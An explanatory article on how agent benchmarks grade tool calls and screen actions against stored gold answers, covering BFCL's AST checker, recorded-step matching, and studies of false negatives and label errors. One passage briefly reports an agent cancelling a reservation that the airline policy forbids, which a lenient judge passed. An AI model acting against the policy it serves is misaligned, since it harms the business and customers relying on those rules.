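# Reference-matching grading and label errors in agent action benchmarks

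## What is a gold action, and how is an agent's action compared with it?

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software. Given a request such as "move my flight to Tuesday", the model writes a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments. Another program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes another call or replies to the user. This continues until the task ends. Some agents work through a screen instead, by tapping, clicking, scrolling and typing. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it did and observed during one task.

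Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic grader. For each task, many benchmarks store a gold action, which is the call or sequence of calls that the benchmark's creators consider correct. The grader compares the agent's action with the gold action and issues a pass or a fail, called the official verdict. This method, known as reference matching, can produce a wrong verdict when a correct action differs from the gold action or when the gold action itself is wrong.

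### What a benchmark item contains

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a user query, a starting state of the environment, a set of available tools and an expected outcome. The expected outcome is the gold label, which can be a gold action, a gold final state or a phrase the agent's reply must contain.

Items vary a lot in size. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced what is now the standard test of function calling. A page on Inspect Evals' version of *BFCL* reproduces one of the test's smallest items, in which a user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The agent has only one function available, and the gold action is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

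*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks built on a working database. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one retail task, a language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The gold label is one call that changes the database (the return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card) and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", that must appear in the agent's replies. The agent sees neither the customer's instructions nor the gold label.

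### Why authors store one answer

Benchmarks compare an agent's action with a gold action mostly because the alternatives take much more work. When Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read complete trajectories, reviewing 496 tasks took 89 hours of work, or about 10.8 minutes per task. A program that compares two calls takes almost no effort to run and always returns the same result.

Reference matching also does not need a live environment, which matters most for phone agents. *PersonalAlign* (2026) explains that many everyday apps do not run on emulators, so a live test needs physical phones and a person to inspect every run. Even then, the results shift with the app version and the phone model. *Android in the Wild* (2023), an early dataset of phone recordings, describes offline grading as cheaper and reproducible "at the expense of accuracy".

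A single stored answer is fair only if the task has a single answer, so benchmark authors work to rule out alternatives. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions, ran an agent on them, looked for ambiguities and rewrote them until they believed only one final database was possible. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with little or no success. For *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), a set of travel-booking tasks, annotators kept only the shortest valid path. If two functions could both find a city's coordinates, the annotators did not offer both in the same task. If a search for New York returned several location codes, they deleted all but one. This makes the grading cleaner but presumably makes the tasks less realistic, since a search in a real booking does return several codes.

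### The comparison rules, from strict to loose

1. An identical-string rule compares the agent's call with the gold call character by character. *PluginEval* (2026), a function-calling benchmark, rejects exact string matching for arguments, because two arguments can mean the same thing and be written differently.
2. AST matching parses a call into its structure (an abstract syntax tree) and compares the function name and the arguments' names, types and values with those of the gold call. Spacing and the order of named arguments stop mattering, and Patil and colleagues stress that the method scales easily to thousands of functions.
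3. Recorded-step matching is for agents that use screens: a test program presents a screen from a recorded demonstration and checks the agent's next action against the recorded one, and the share of steps that match is the agent's step accuracy. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), for example, a click must land inside the recorded element's box, typed text must match the recorded text, and a scroll must go in the recorded direction.
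4. An execution-result rule runs the agent's call and compares what comes back with what the gold call returns. Zhong and colleagues use it to accept a hotel search that omits `adults=1` when one adult is the default.
5. A final-state rule ignores the route and compares the environment after the task, often a database, with a gold final state. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that several different sequences of tool calls can satisfy the same request.
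6. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether the trajectory succeeded. Some judges receive the gold call and must treat it as the only standard, as in *PluginEval*, while others work from the transcript alone.

Rules 4 and 5 are commonly called execution-based grading, and rule 5 alone is called state-based grading. The rules are only roughly ordered by strictness. Recorded-step matching accepts a tap that lands slightly off-centre, yet it fails an agent that reaches the same place through another menu. Benchmarks also mix the rules. Zhong and colleagues combine identical calls, identical results and a language model's judgment, and *τ-bench* checks for required strings as well as comparing final databases.

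### An illustration: booking a table

The following example is invented. A user writes: "Book a table for two at Trattoria Roma on Friday 12 June 2026 at 7 pm." The agent has one tool, `book_table`, which accepts dates in any common format. The gold call is:

`book_table(restaurant="Trattoria Roma", date="2026-06-12", time="19:00", party_size=2)`

Now take four calls that an agent might make.

- Identical: the same text as the gold call.
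- Rewritten: the same booking, but with `date="12 June 2026"`.
- Wrong: the same text except for `date="2026-06-19"`, a week late.
- Right, with a bad gold label: here suppose that the annotator slipped and stored 19 June in the gold call. The agent books 12 June, as the user asked.

The same booking in a phone app illustrates recorded-step matching. The user can tap a day on a calendar or type the date into a box. The person in the recording tapped the 12th (or, with the bad gold label, the 19th). The rewritten action is to type the date.

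| Rule | Identical | Rewritten | Wrong | Right, bad gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical string | pass | fail* | fail | fail* |
| AST matching | pass | fail* | fail | fail* |
| Recorded step | pass | fail* | fail | fail* |
| Execution result | pass | pass | fail | fail* |
| Final state | pass | pass | fail | fail* |
| LLM judge with the gold call | pass | pass | fail | fail* |
| LLM judge without the gold call | pass | pass | fail | pass |

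The two bottom rows assume a judge that makes no mistakes of its own, which is optimistic. The AST row assumes the author did not list "12 June 2026" as an acceptable alternative.

Each asterisk marks a false negative, which is a correct action that the grader fails. A false positive is a wrong action that the grader passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues write $y$ for the benchmark's verdict and $h$ for the verdict of an expert who has read the trajectory, so a false negative is $y=0, h=1$ and a false positive is $y=1, h=0$. The table contains no false positives, but grading the wrong call against the bad gold label would produce one under every rule except the judge that works without the gold call.

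### Three causes of a wrong verdict

The terms "false negative" and "false positive" describe the direction of a mistake, not its cause. A benchmark's maintainer needs to know which of three causes produced the mistake to decide what to repair.

A matching error is a wrong verdict caused by the comparison rule when the gold label is right, so the fix is a better rule. The "rewritten" column has three examples. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system that chooses a model for each tool-calling request, reports a real case in which BFCL's checker rejected "15 June" because the gold call had "15th June". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a grader that penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…".

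Matching can also produce false positives. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a search for a required phrase has to handle negation, since a reply can contain the phrase right after a "not". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own grader can pass an agent that breaks the shop's policy by returning the water bottle without first asking the customer to confirm.

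A label error is a gold label that is itself wrong, as in the table's last column. Loosening the rule does not help. The verdict stays "fail" down the column until the row for a judge that never receives the gold call. Someone has to find the wrong label and replace it. *Switchcraft* has a real example from ConFETTI, a dataset of multi-turn conversations. A user wants an appointment at 4:20 PM Eastern time (20:20 UTC), but the gold call books 09:20 UTC.

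A task defect is a fault that makes any single verdict unfair because the task is ambiguous, impossible or out of date. For example, if a user asks for a table "on Friday" and the item doesn't establish today's date, an agent could defensibly book the 12th, book the 19th or ask the user a question. *Switchcraft* also found this kind of defect in ConFETTI, where users asked to fly on 25 December without giving a year, but the gold call used 2023. The repair added the year to the user's words and left the gold call unchanged. Anthropic describes the same kind of defect in coding tasks that ask for a script without naming a file path, when the tests look for it at a particular path.

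Zhu and colleagues instead distinguish outcome validity (a positive result means that the task succeeded) from task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test), and they put the check for wrong gold annotations under task validity. The threefold split is more convenient for repair work because editing gold labels and rewriting requests are different jobs.

Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. If the loophole is legitimate, the grader made a matching error by accepting only one final state. If the policy's author never meant to allow it, the policy text is defective, and an airline might well agree with the failing grade.

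### The verdict as a test oracle

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978 and define it formally. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts behaviour $a$, and let $G(a)$ mean that $a$ is acceptable. The oracle is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, meaning it has no false positives, and complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, meaning it has no false negatives. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. They call $G$ the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Benchmark papers use the same phrase for the stored answer, which is unfortunate because a stored answer can be wrong.

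A benchmark's grader is a test oracle in this sense. Barr and colleagues allow an oracle to give no answer for some behaviours, but a benchmark's grader has to score every task, so it must also give a pass or a fail on the ambiguous request for "Friday". *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) notes that such an oracle always returns a verdict, but the verdict is not necessarily valid.

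Im's own experiment, on 2,160 customer-service episodes from *τ²-bench*, shows how much two oracles can disagree. In one episode, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, the airline's policy forbids it, and the agent cancels anyway. The benchmark's own scoring fails the episode because the final database differs from the gold state. An LLM judge working from the transcript, which ends politely, passes it. Across all episodes, the judge, a small model (GPT-4.1 mini), repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

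To find out whether the judge or the benchmark's scoring was wrong, Im and a second annotator labelled 120 episodes by hand and weighted them to represent the whole set. When assessing whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the judge wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. The benchmark's scoring did much better overall, wrongly passing 7.0% and wrongly failing 11.2%. The human labels also only approximate $G$, since the two annotators agreed on this question in 84% of episodes before they discussed their differences.

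## How does AST matching work, and which correct tool calls does it reject?

The best-known AST matcher is the checker for single-turn tests in the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark from Berkeley's Gorilla project. Other projects have reused this checker on their own data. In a single-turn test, the agent receives one request and the descriptions of one or more functions, and must reply with the right call or calls. BFCL's official software documentation lists four versions. The first introduced AST matching, and the second added "live" tests, whose functions came from companies and open-source developers. The third added multi-turn tests, where the grader runs the calls instead of matching them, and the fourth added web search and memory.

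### The checker, step by step

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) discusses a BFCL item in which a user asks how humid "Miami,Florida" will be over the next seven days. The agent should call `weather.humidity_forecast` with a `location` and a number of days. The checker goes through five steps.

1. It parses the call into its syntax tree. Text that does not parse as a call fails.
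2. It compares the function's name with the gold name. Some model providers do not allow dots in function names, so `weather_humidity_forecast` also passes.
3. It checks that every required argument is present. An argument that the function's description does not mention fails the call.
4. It compares the type of each value with the type in the description. A whole number can stand in for a decimal, and a tuple for a list.
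5. It looks up each value in a list of accepted answers, which BFCL keeps apart from the questions, in a folder that NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* shows as `possible_answer`. For `location`, the list is "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

When a request needs several calls, one bad call fails the whole answer. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models for function calling, describes this as an all-or-nothing principle and notes that the checker compares lists in order.

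The rule is easy to write down. Let $f$ be the function that the agent calls and $f^*$ the gold function. Let $v_i$ be the agent's value for argument $i$, and $A_i$ the list of accepted values. Once the argument names and types are in order,

$$\text{pass} \iff f = f^* \ \text{ and } \ v_i \in A_i \text{ for every } i.$$

BFCL's gold label is a bit more generous than one stored call, because it lists accepted values for each argument. But a correct call still fails if it writes any value in a way the list omits, and this becomes more likely as the number of arguments grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each list covers 95% of the ways in which correct agents write a value, and that the gaps are independent. A correct call with one free-text argument then passes 95% of the time. *Switchcraft* discusses a BFCL request for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, which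 takes three calls, each with a city and a state. All six strings have to match, and $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$, so about a quarter of the correct answers would fail.

A list can also include wrong values. The Miami list includes "FL", so an agent that requested the humidity of Florida as a whole would pass.

### Why match calls instead of running them?

The main reason for checking calls without running them is scale. In their lay summary, Patil and colleagues write that the checker looks at a call's structure "rather than running every tool for real". Running a call requires working code behind the function, often an account with some company, and data that doesn't change between tests, whereas a humidity forecast, for example, changes every day. *Switchcraft* needed verdicts on far more calls, for use as training labels, and its researchers also ruled out execution because many of the functions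 belonged to private third parties.

There is limited evidence that matching agrees with execution, considering how widely matching is used. Patil (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Use Tools at Scale*, reports that an AST metric correlates strongly with accuracy. That metric was used for an earlier system, also called Gorilla, which writes calls to machine-learning libraries. The metric searches a database of known calls for one that matches part of the model's call, and the model may add an optional argument such as `pretrained=True` without penalty. BFCL's checker is stricter about arguments, so the correlation applies only partly to it. Patil also gives an example of a correct library call inside a program that has a bug elsewhere. Matching correctly passes this call, but a test that runs the whole program would fail it.

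BFCL used to publish AST and execution scores side by side. In a snapshot from June 2024, *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) lists IBM's 20-billion-parameter model at 84.11 on the AST tests and 86.50 on the executed ones. The scores are close, but they come from different test items, so the two methods could still grade many individual calls differently. Grading the same calls with both methods would show how often that happens.

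BFCL's makers remain confident in AST evaluation for single-turn calls. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a post by Salesforce and Berkeley researchers, calls it "still the gold standard" for zero-shot function calling, meaning calls to functions the model has not seen before. However, the method counts for less in the overall score than it once did. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the components of one model's score on version 4 of the leaderboard, which add up to the published total of 69.57% if the live and older single-turn tests count for 10% each.

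### Five kinds of call that the checker wrongly rejects

*Switchcraft* ran BFCL's checker on five datasets, read the rejected calls, and found five recurring faults. The paper illustrates each with a real call by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat.

In the simplest case, AST matching rejects a correct call because its array items are in a different order from the gold call's. For a book search, the model sent `keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"]`, while the gold call had the same keywords in reverse order. BFCL's checker compares the lists with Python's equality operator, which treats them as different, although a library catalogue would presumably treat them as the same search.

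The checker can also reject a correct call for omitting an argument that has a default value. The model called `top_players_by_matchmaking(limit=50)`, and the gold call was the same with `page=0` added. The function's description says that `page` is 0 by default, so the two calls do the same thing. The checker doesn't use the defaults given in the description, and it treats every argument in the gold call as required.

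The third fault concerns how strings and timestamps are written. The model gave a birth date as `"1990-05-15T00:00:00"`, but the gold value ended in "Z", which marks Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In the earlier example of "15 June" against "15th June", the call also had "Office conference room" where the gold call had a lower-case "office". The checker ignores case, so the "th" must have caused the rejection. *Switchcraft* describes the comparison as plain equality apart from case. BFCL's published code also drops spaces and common punctuation, but this removes neither the "Z" nor the "th".

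The other two faults are odder, because the checker rejects calls that are identical to the gold call.

One is the handling of nested objects. In a call to `sync_salesforce_data`, the argument `authentication_details` contained login details for Salesforce and for a second system, Pega. The model's value was identical to the gold value, but the checker raised an error and marked the item wrong. The function's description gave the argument's type as "object", the name for such a structure in JSON Schema (the usual format for describing functions to a model), and "object" is missing from the table BFCL's checker uses to translate type names into Python types. The same error occurs with any list of objects, such as the courses and grades in a call to `calculate_gpa`. Adding the missing type would not fix this, because the checker also has no code for comparing the contents of two objects.

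The other fault is in how the checker handles lists of lists. The model called `find_common_elements` with three lists of numbers, `[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]]`, again exactly as in the gold call. BFCL stores accepted answers as a list, so a stored list of lists could mean "these three lists together" or "any one of these three lists". The checker always assumes the second meaning, so it rejects the call because no single list equals the model's three. In principle, it could also accept a wrong call, since an agent that sent only `[1,2,3,4,5]` would match one of the supposed alternatives.

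All five are matching errors, so they should be fixed in the checker. *Switchcraft*'s checker ignores order when comparing simple lists, takes default values from the function's description, and converts strings and timestamps to a common format. It also compares nested objects part by part and uses the function's description to decide what a list of lists means.

### The same outputs under two checkers

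To see how much this matters, the researchers graded the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with BFCL's original checker and with their own. The BFCL row covers 2,351 single-turn tests. The other four datasets are from outside BFCL. Glaive and Hermes are collections of function-calling examples, xLAM-60K contains 60,000 single-turn requests from Salesforce, and ConFETTI consists of human-written conversations.

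| Dataset | Entries | Accuracy, original checker | Accuracy, repaired checker | Only the repaired checker accepts | Only the original checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |
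| All five | 155,611 | 35.08% | 85.84% | 79,446 | 470 |

*Switchcraft* labels the last two columns "FN" and "FP", for false negatives and false positives. These labels are accurate only if the repaired checker is always right, because the columns count disagreements between two programs.

On BFCL's own data, the repaired checker raises the acceptance rate by 2.6 percentage points. It accepts 67 of the roughly 373 answers that the original checker rejected, or 18%. On xLAM-60K, the original checker rejects four out of five of the calls that the repaired checker accepts.

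The gap is small in one row and large in the others partly because BFCL's data uses type names that its checker recognizes. In the dice question from the first section, as Inspect Evals reproduces it, the function's description uses "dict" and "float". JSON Schema's names are "object" and "number", and the checker's table lacks both. BFCL's own items can avoid these names, but data from elsewhere that uses them crashes the checker.

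The accepted answers probably explain much of the rest. BFCL's lists were written for this checker and could include a second spelling wherever one seemed necessary. The gold calls in a dataset such as xLAM-60K were not written for BFCL's lookup, so they include no alternative to match a call that omits a default or reverses a list. The comparison gives totals by dataset but not by fault, so it doesn't show how many of the 79,446 rejections came from crashes and how many from different wording.

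ConFETTI's zero is the clearest sign of a format problem, because a model that gets 53% under one checker is unlikely to have made real errors on all 506 entries. *CONFETTI* (2025) itself scores function and argument names as right or wrong. For string values, it replaces exact lookup with AlignScore, a model that rates how well two texts agree in meaning.

BFCL's published single-turn scores come from the data in the first row, so these results don't imply that those scores are 50 points too low. The large gaps are a problem for people who apply the checker to other datasets, where a low score can be due almost entirely to the checker.

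### What happens when the user rewords the request

The first row is also limited because it measures the checker on requests in their original wording. The people who wrote the answer lists worked from that wording, but real users phrase requests in other ways.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested this on 200 BFCL items. They had Llama 3.1 70B reword each request without changing its meaning, and one of the two researchers read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning. They ran nine models on both versions and graded the calls by AST matching alone. Every model scored 8% to 19% lower, in relative terms, on the rewritten requests. Llama 3.1 70B itself dropped from 96.5% to 82.5%, and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B from 94.5% to 77.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest drop, from 91.5% to 84.5%.

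This may not mean that the models are fragile. The rewritten humidity question asks about "Miami,FL", and the agents pass "Miami, FL" as the location. The call fails because that spelling isn't on the list, but the agents don't seem to have done anything wrong.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor sorted the failures by type and found that 70–90% came from a mismatch in an argument's value. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, failed 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the rewritten ones. If the range holds for that model, value mismatches account for roughly 25 to 31 of the 35. The researchers conclude that the evaluation method explains most of these failures, rather than the agents' sensitivity to wording.

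The method seems to explain a lot, but 70–90% is better read as an upper limit than as a measurement. A value mismatch only means the agent's value wasn't on the list. Some of those values will be acceptable, like "Miami, FL", and others will be mistakes, such as a wrong number. To separate them, someone would have to read each failed call and decide whether it does what the user asked. The percentage is also a share of all failures on the rewritten requests, not of the drop, so it includes failures the model would have had anyway.

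Wording also appears to affect what agents do. *Lost in the Request* (2026) varied the style of requests to assistants that handle email and similar work, and found that indirect and formal requests mainly reduced how often the agents completed the required actions. That study used different benchmarks and metrics, so its results can't be subtracted from the BFCL drop, but they make it unlikely that better answer lists would eliminate the drop.

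In a second experiment, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the same requests but added related functions, raising the average number available from 2.7 to 5.6. Scores fell by 1–8%, and they regard these failures as genuine, but one of their examples is debatable. Asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, an agent fetched the whole league table, which contains the answer, instead of calling the function that returns one team's position. The gold call predates the new functions. The researchers removed any new function that was equivalent to an old one, but one that isn't equivalent can still be enough to fulfil the request.

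### What a looser checker may wrongly accept

The obvious remedy is to compare meanings instead of spellings, which is what Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor propose and what *Switchcraft* partly does. If two strings still differ after the repaired checker has put them into a common format, and the gold string contains a space, the checker turns both into lists of numbers with DistilBERT, a small language model. It then computes their cosine similarity,

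$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, point in the same direction. A similarity of 0.85 or more counts as a match.

The similarity test is still a comparison rule, and somebody chose its 0.85 threshold. The formatting step doesn't remove the ordinal ending, so "15th June" matches "15 June" only because of the similarity test. An agent that wrote "16th June" would face the same test. The 15 June and 16 June dates look alike and appear in the same kinds of sentences, so a general-purpose language model may well give them a similarity above 0.85. *Switchcraft*'s account of its abandoned designs gives some reason to worry. The researchers dropped a word-overlap score because calls that did the wrong thing could still score highly, and when choosing which model should handle a request, they found that cosine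 similarity could not separate easily confused cases.

The other repairs carry risks too. Ignoring the order of a list works for search keywords but not for the stops on a route. If a function takes latitude and longitude as one list, the repaired checker, as described, would pass a call that swaps them. The researchers recognised this risk for whole calls, and they switched to a version that respects call order on one dataset where each call changes the state that the next one depends on.

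*Switchcraft* treats the birth date timestamps with and without a final "Z" as the same instant. Under ISO 8601, the standard for writing dates and times, a time without a zone marker is local time, so the two match only where local time is UTC. The difference doesn't matter for a birth date, but for a 4:20 pm appointment in New York in summer it is four hours.

The looser rule also fails to accept some correct answers. The researchers count "IL" as a correct way to write "Illinois", but the similarity test doesn't run because "Illinois" has no space in it. The repaired checker would apparently still reject "IL" unless the answer list includes both forms.

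Some of the 79,446 extra acceptances may be mistakes. The researchers tested their checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries, and an LLM judge, GPT-4o. The manual review is the most reassuring, and the judge is less so. The researchers had already decided against using an LLM judge in place of the checker, partly because it often passed calls with subtly wrong values. A judge that makes this error is poorly suited to detecting when the checker is too lenient.

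On BFCL's data, the repair can't have inflated the score by more than about three points, even if all 67 extra acceptances were wrong. On xLAM-60K, if one in twenty of the 39,302 extra acceptances were wrong, the repaired score would be 3.3 points too high. That score would still be far closer to the truth than 17.35%, but the error would be larger than many differences between competing models. Accepting calls identical to the gold call doesn't carry this risk, since it requires no judgment about meaning.

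A grader can reduce these errors by being lenient about some arguments and strict about others. The judge in *PluginEval* accepts aliases, different formats and equivalent numbers, but it must treat time strictly, so a range of dates does not match a gold answer that names a single day. This seems more sensible than one threshold for every string, but some calls still can't be judged from their text alone. *Switchcraft* also accepts "CHI" for Chicago in the sales-tax request. A person would understand the abbreviation, but only the tax function's documentation or a test run can show whether the function accepts it.

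## Why does matching one recorded step undercount agents that use screens?

BFCL's checker has a list of accepted values for each argument. Benchmarks for agents that tap, click and type usually store only one action per screen, the one a person took while recording the task. Most screens offer more than one sensible next action, so an agent can fail a step by choosing a correct action that differs from the recorded one.

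### How a recording becomes a test

Annotators carry out tasks on a phone or computer while software saves each screen and the action they took on it. *Android in the Wild* contains 715,142 recordings made this way. For websites, *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Mind2Web dataset has 2,350 recorded tasks, averaging 7.3 steps each.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, write a recording as

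$$\tau = ((a_0, o_0), (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T)),$$

where $o_i$ is a saved screen and $a_i$ is the person's action. At step $i$, the agent receives the task, the screen and a history built from the recorded steps before it. After comparing the agent's action with $a_i$, the test program moves on to the next recorded screen, whatever the agent chose. No app is running, so the agent's action has no effect. Many benchmarks report a whole-task score alongside step accuracy, and it counts a task only if every step matches.

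A typical grader also requires the action to be of the same type as the recorded one, such as a tap, a scroll or a press of the back button. It accepts a tap outside the recorded element's box if the tap lands within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded point.

*Android in the Wild* introduced the 14% allowance in 2023, and *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* still used it in October 2026. The original version is looser because it enlarges each element's box to 240% of its size and compares only the axis of a scroll, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

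Other graders use different tolerances. *MAGA* (2026) allows a tap to miss by up to 7% of the screen's shorter side and accepts typed text that shares enough words with the recorded text. *ElderBench* (2026) allows a tap to miss by up to 50 pixels. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, a 14% tolerance is about 151 pixels and a 7% tolerance is about 76. A tap that misses by 100 pixels could therefore pass in one paper and fail in another, which makes step accuracies hard to compare across papers.

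All of these allowances are for imprecise aim. They do nothing for an agent that deliberately chooses a different element.

### Several right actions, one credited

Suppose a user wants a recipe for lentil soup. The agent sees a recorded screen from a recipe app, with "lentil soup" already in the search box. It could tap the search button, press Enter, or tap a suggested result that reads "lentil soup", and all three would bring up the recipes.

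The person in the recording tapped the suggestion. An agent that presses Enter fails because its action type is different. An agent that taps the search button matches the action type but not the location, so it also fails unless the button happens to be close enough to the suggestion to count as a match.

*Android in the Wild* reports the same problem in its data. Pressing the phone's back button usually does the same thing as pressing an app's back arrow, but the paper's grader treats them as different actions.

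As with calls that have many arguments, wrong rejections compound when a task passes only if every step matches the recording. An agent that makes no mistakes but chooses the recorded option at nine steps out of ten would pass only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of eight-step tasks.

In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had people mark every valid action on 4,173 phone screens. The average was 2.95 per screen, from which the researchers infer that a single-answer benchmark has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. The 66% figure assumes that an agent picks among the valid actions at random, but real agents presumably favour the obvious one, as the people in the recordings did.

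Their direct measurement is more informative. They graded one phone agent, running on GPT-4.1, in several ways on the same tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs live apps. Three human judges who read the full records of the agent's live runs put its success rate at 32.27%. Matching against one recorded action per step gave 16.18%, about half.

An agent's score also depends on whether it shares the habits of the people in the recordings. In *AMEX*, Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected a new set of phone recordings and tested their agent on it. The agent scored 69.3% when trained on the new set, but 45.6% when trained on *Android in the Wild*. They note that annotators for *Android in the Wild* tended to search for an app by name, while their own annotators preferred to browse the app library. The two sets also contain different versions of the apps, so habits explain only part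 of the gap.

### What people found when they re-checked *Android in the Wild*

Chai and colleagues also had annotators re-check part of the *Android in the Wild* test set, because they suspected that their agent, SphAgent, had been marked wrong for many correct actions. SphAgent had matched 78.72% of the recorded actions.

Two sets of episodes came from a 5% subsample. The "Mis-Match Random" set came from episodes where SphAgent matched the recording at only about 66% of steps, and the "Random" set came from the remaining episodes. Despite the names, neither is a random sample of the whole test set. The annotators removed repeated screens, then judged both the agent's action and the recorded action on each remaining screen.

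| Actions that people judged | Correct, poorly matching episodes | Correct, remaining episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SphAgent's | 86.43% | 93.95% |
| The recorded person's | 81.25% | 93.43% |

The paper cites 78.72%, 86.43% and 93.95% together as evidence that the test set is misleading. The first is agreement with the recording over the full test set. The other two are the shares of SphAgent's actions that people judged correct, each in a different group of episodes. Because these figures measure different things, subtracting 78.72 from 93.95 doesn't give the size of the undercount.

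The fairest comparison uses only the poorly matching episodes, where the agent agreed with the recording on about 66% of steps, while people accepted 86.43% of its actions. The gap of about 20 points is approximate because the annotators had removed repeated screens.

Errors in the recordings also contribute to the gap. In those same episodes, annotators judged 18.75% of the recorded actions wrong. Some recordings, for example, declare a task complete when it isn't. Such label errors could in principle account for most of the 20 points, but the annotators also found correct actions that the matching rule had marked wrong. In a task asking for the capital of Spain, the agent and the recorded person tapped different elements, and both were right. The published totals don't separate the two causes.

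Some evidence also supports the original grader. *Android in the Wild* includes a human evaluation of a small set of episodes, an average of 86.5 episodes for each of four test splits. The automatic whole-task score was lower than the human one, and the paper describes it as a lower bound. However, step accuracy tended to rise and fall with the human scores, so a grader that undercounts every agent can still be useful for telling good agents from bad ones.

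### The repair of AndroidControl

AndroidControl is a newer collection of phone recordings, with 15,283 tasks in 833 apps. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) became suspicious of it when training on more of its data sometimes made their models worse. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, they report that about 30% of the benchmark was ambiguous, had valid solutions that the gold labels left out, or was factually wrong.

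Their examples cover all three causes of a wrong verdict:

- Task defect: a task asks for inspiration from a particular artist's work in the DeviantArt app but doesn't make clear how to get there.
- Matching error: a task asks for a venison goulash recipe, and the gold action types the search text. Tapping the search bar first is also correct, but it fails.
- Label error: an art app is already showing the search results that the user wants, and the gold action is a swipe to the left, which achieves nothing.

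The repair had four steps.

1. They changed the rule for taps. They describe the old rule as requiring a tap at, or very near, the recorded point. The new rule accepts a tap anywhere in the box of the element at that point.
2. They ran three models (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) and set aside the items that all three failed.
3. A language model read each of these items along with the failed attempts. It named a cause and proposed a new instruction or a new gold action.
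4. Human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals.

The table gives success rates on the benchmark's hard subset at each stage.

| Model | Original | New tap rule | New tap rule and corrected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |

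Leung and colleagues define success as getting every step of a task right, but the reported success rates look like the percentage of individual steps that were correct. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right type of action only 67.3% of the time on the original version, so it is very unlikely to have completed 61.2% of multi-step tasks without an error.

The new tap rule raised every model's score more than correcting the items did. The rule added 6.9 to 11.5 points, while the corrections added 3.1 to 6.2. The old comparison rule therefore lowered scores more than the bad data did, although the paper mainly emphasizes the data.

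The 30% figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper puts unclear tasks at 24.13% of samples, multiple valid actions at 8.12% and wrong gold labels at 37.63%, or about 70% in total. This can't be 70% of the hard subset, because Qwen3-VL-235B passed 71.7% of it under the new tap rule, and only the items it failed went to the reviewer. The numbers are consistent if about 30% of items were suspect and about 70% of those were flawed, which would put the flawed share of the benchmark closer to a fifth.

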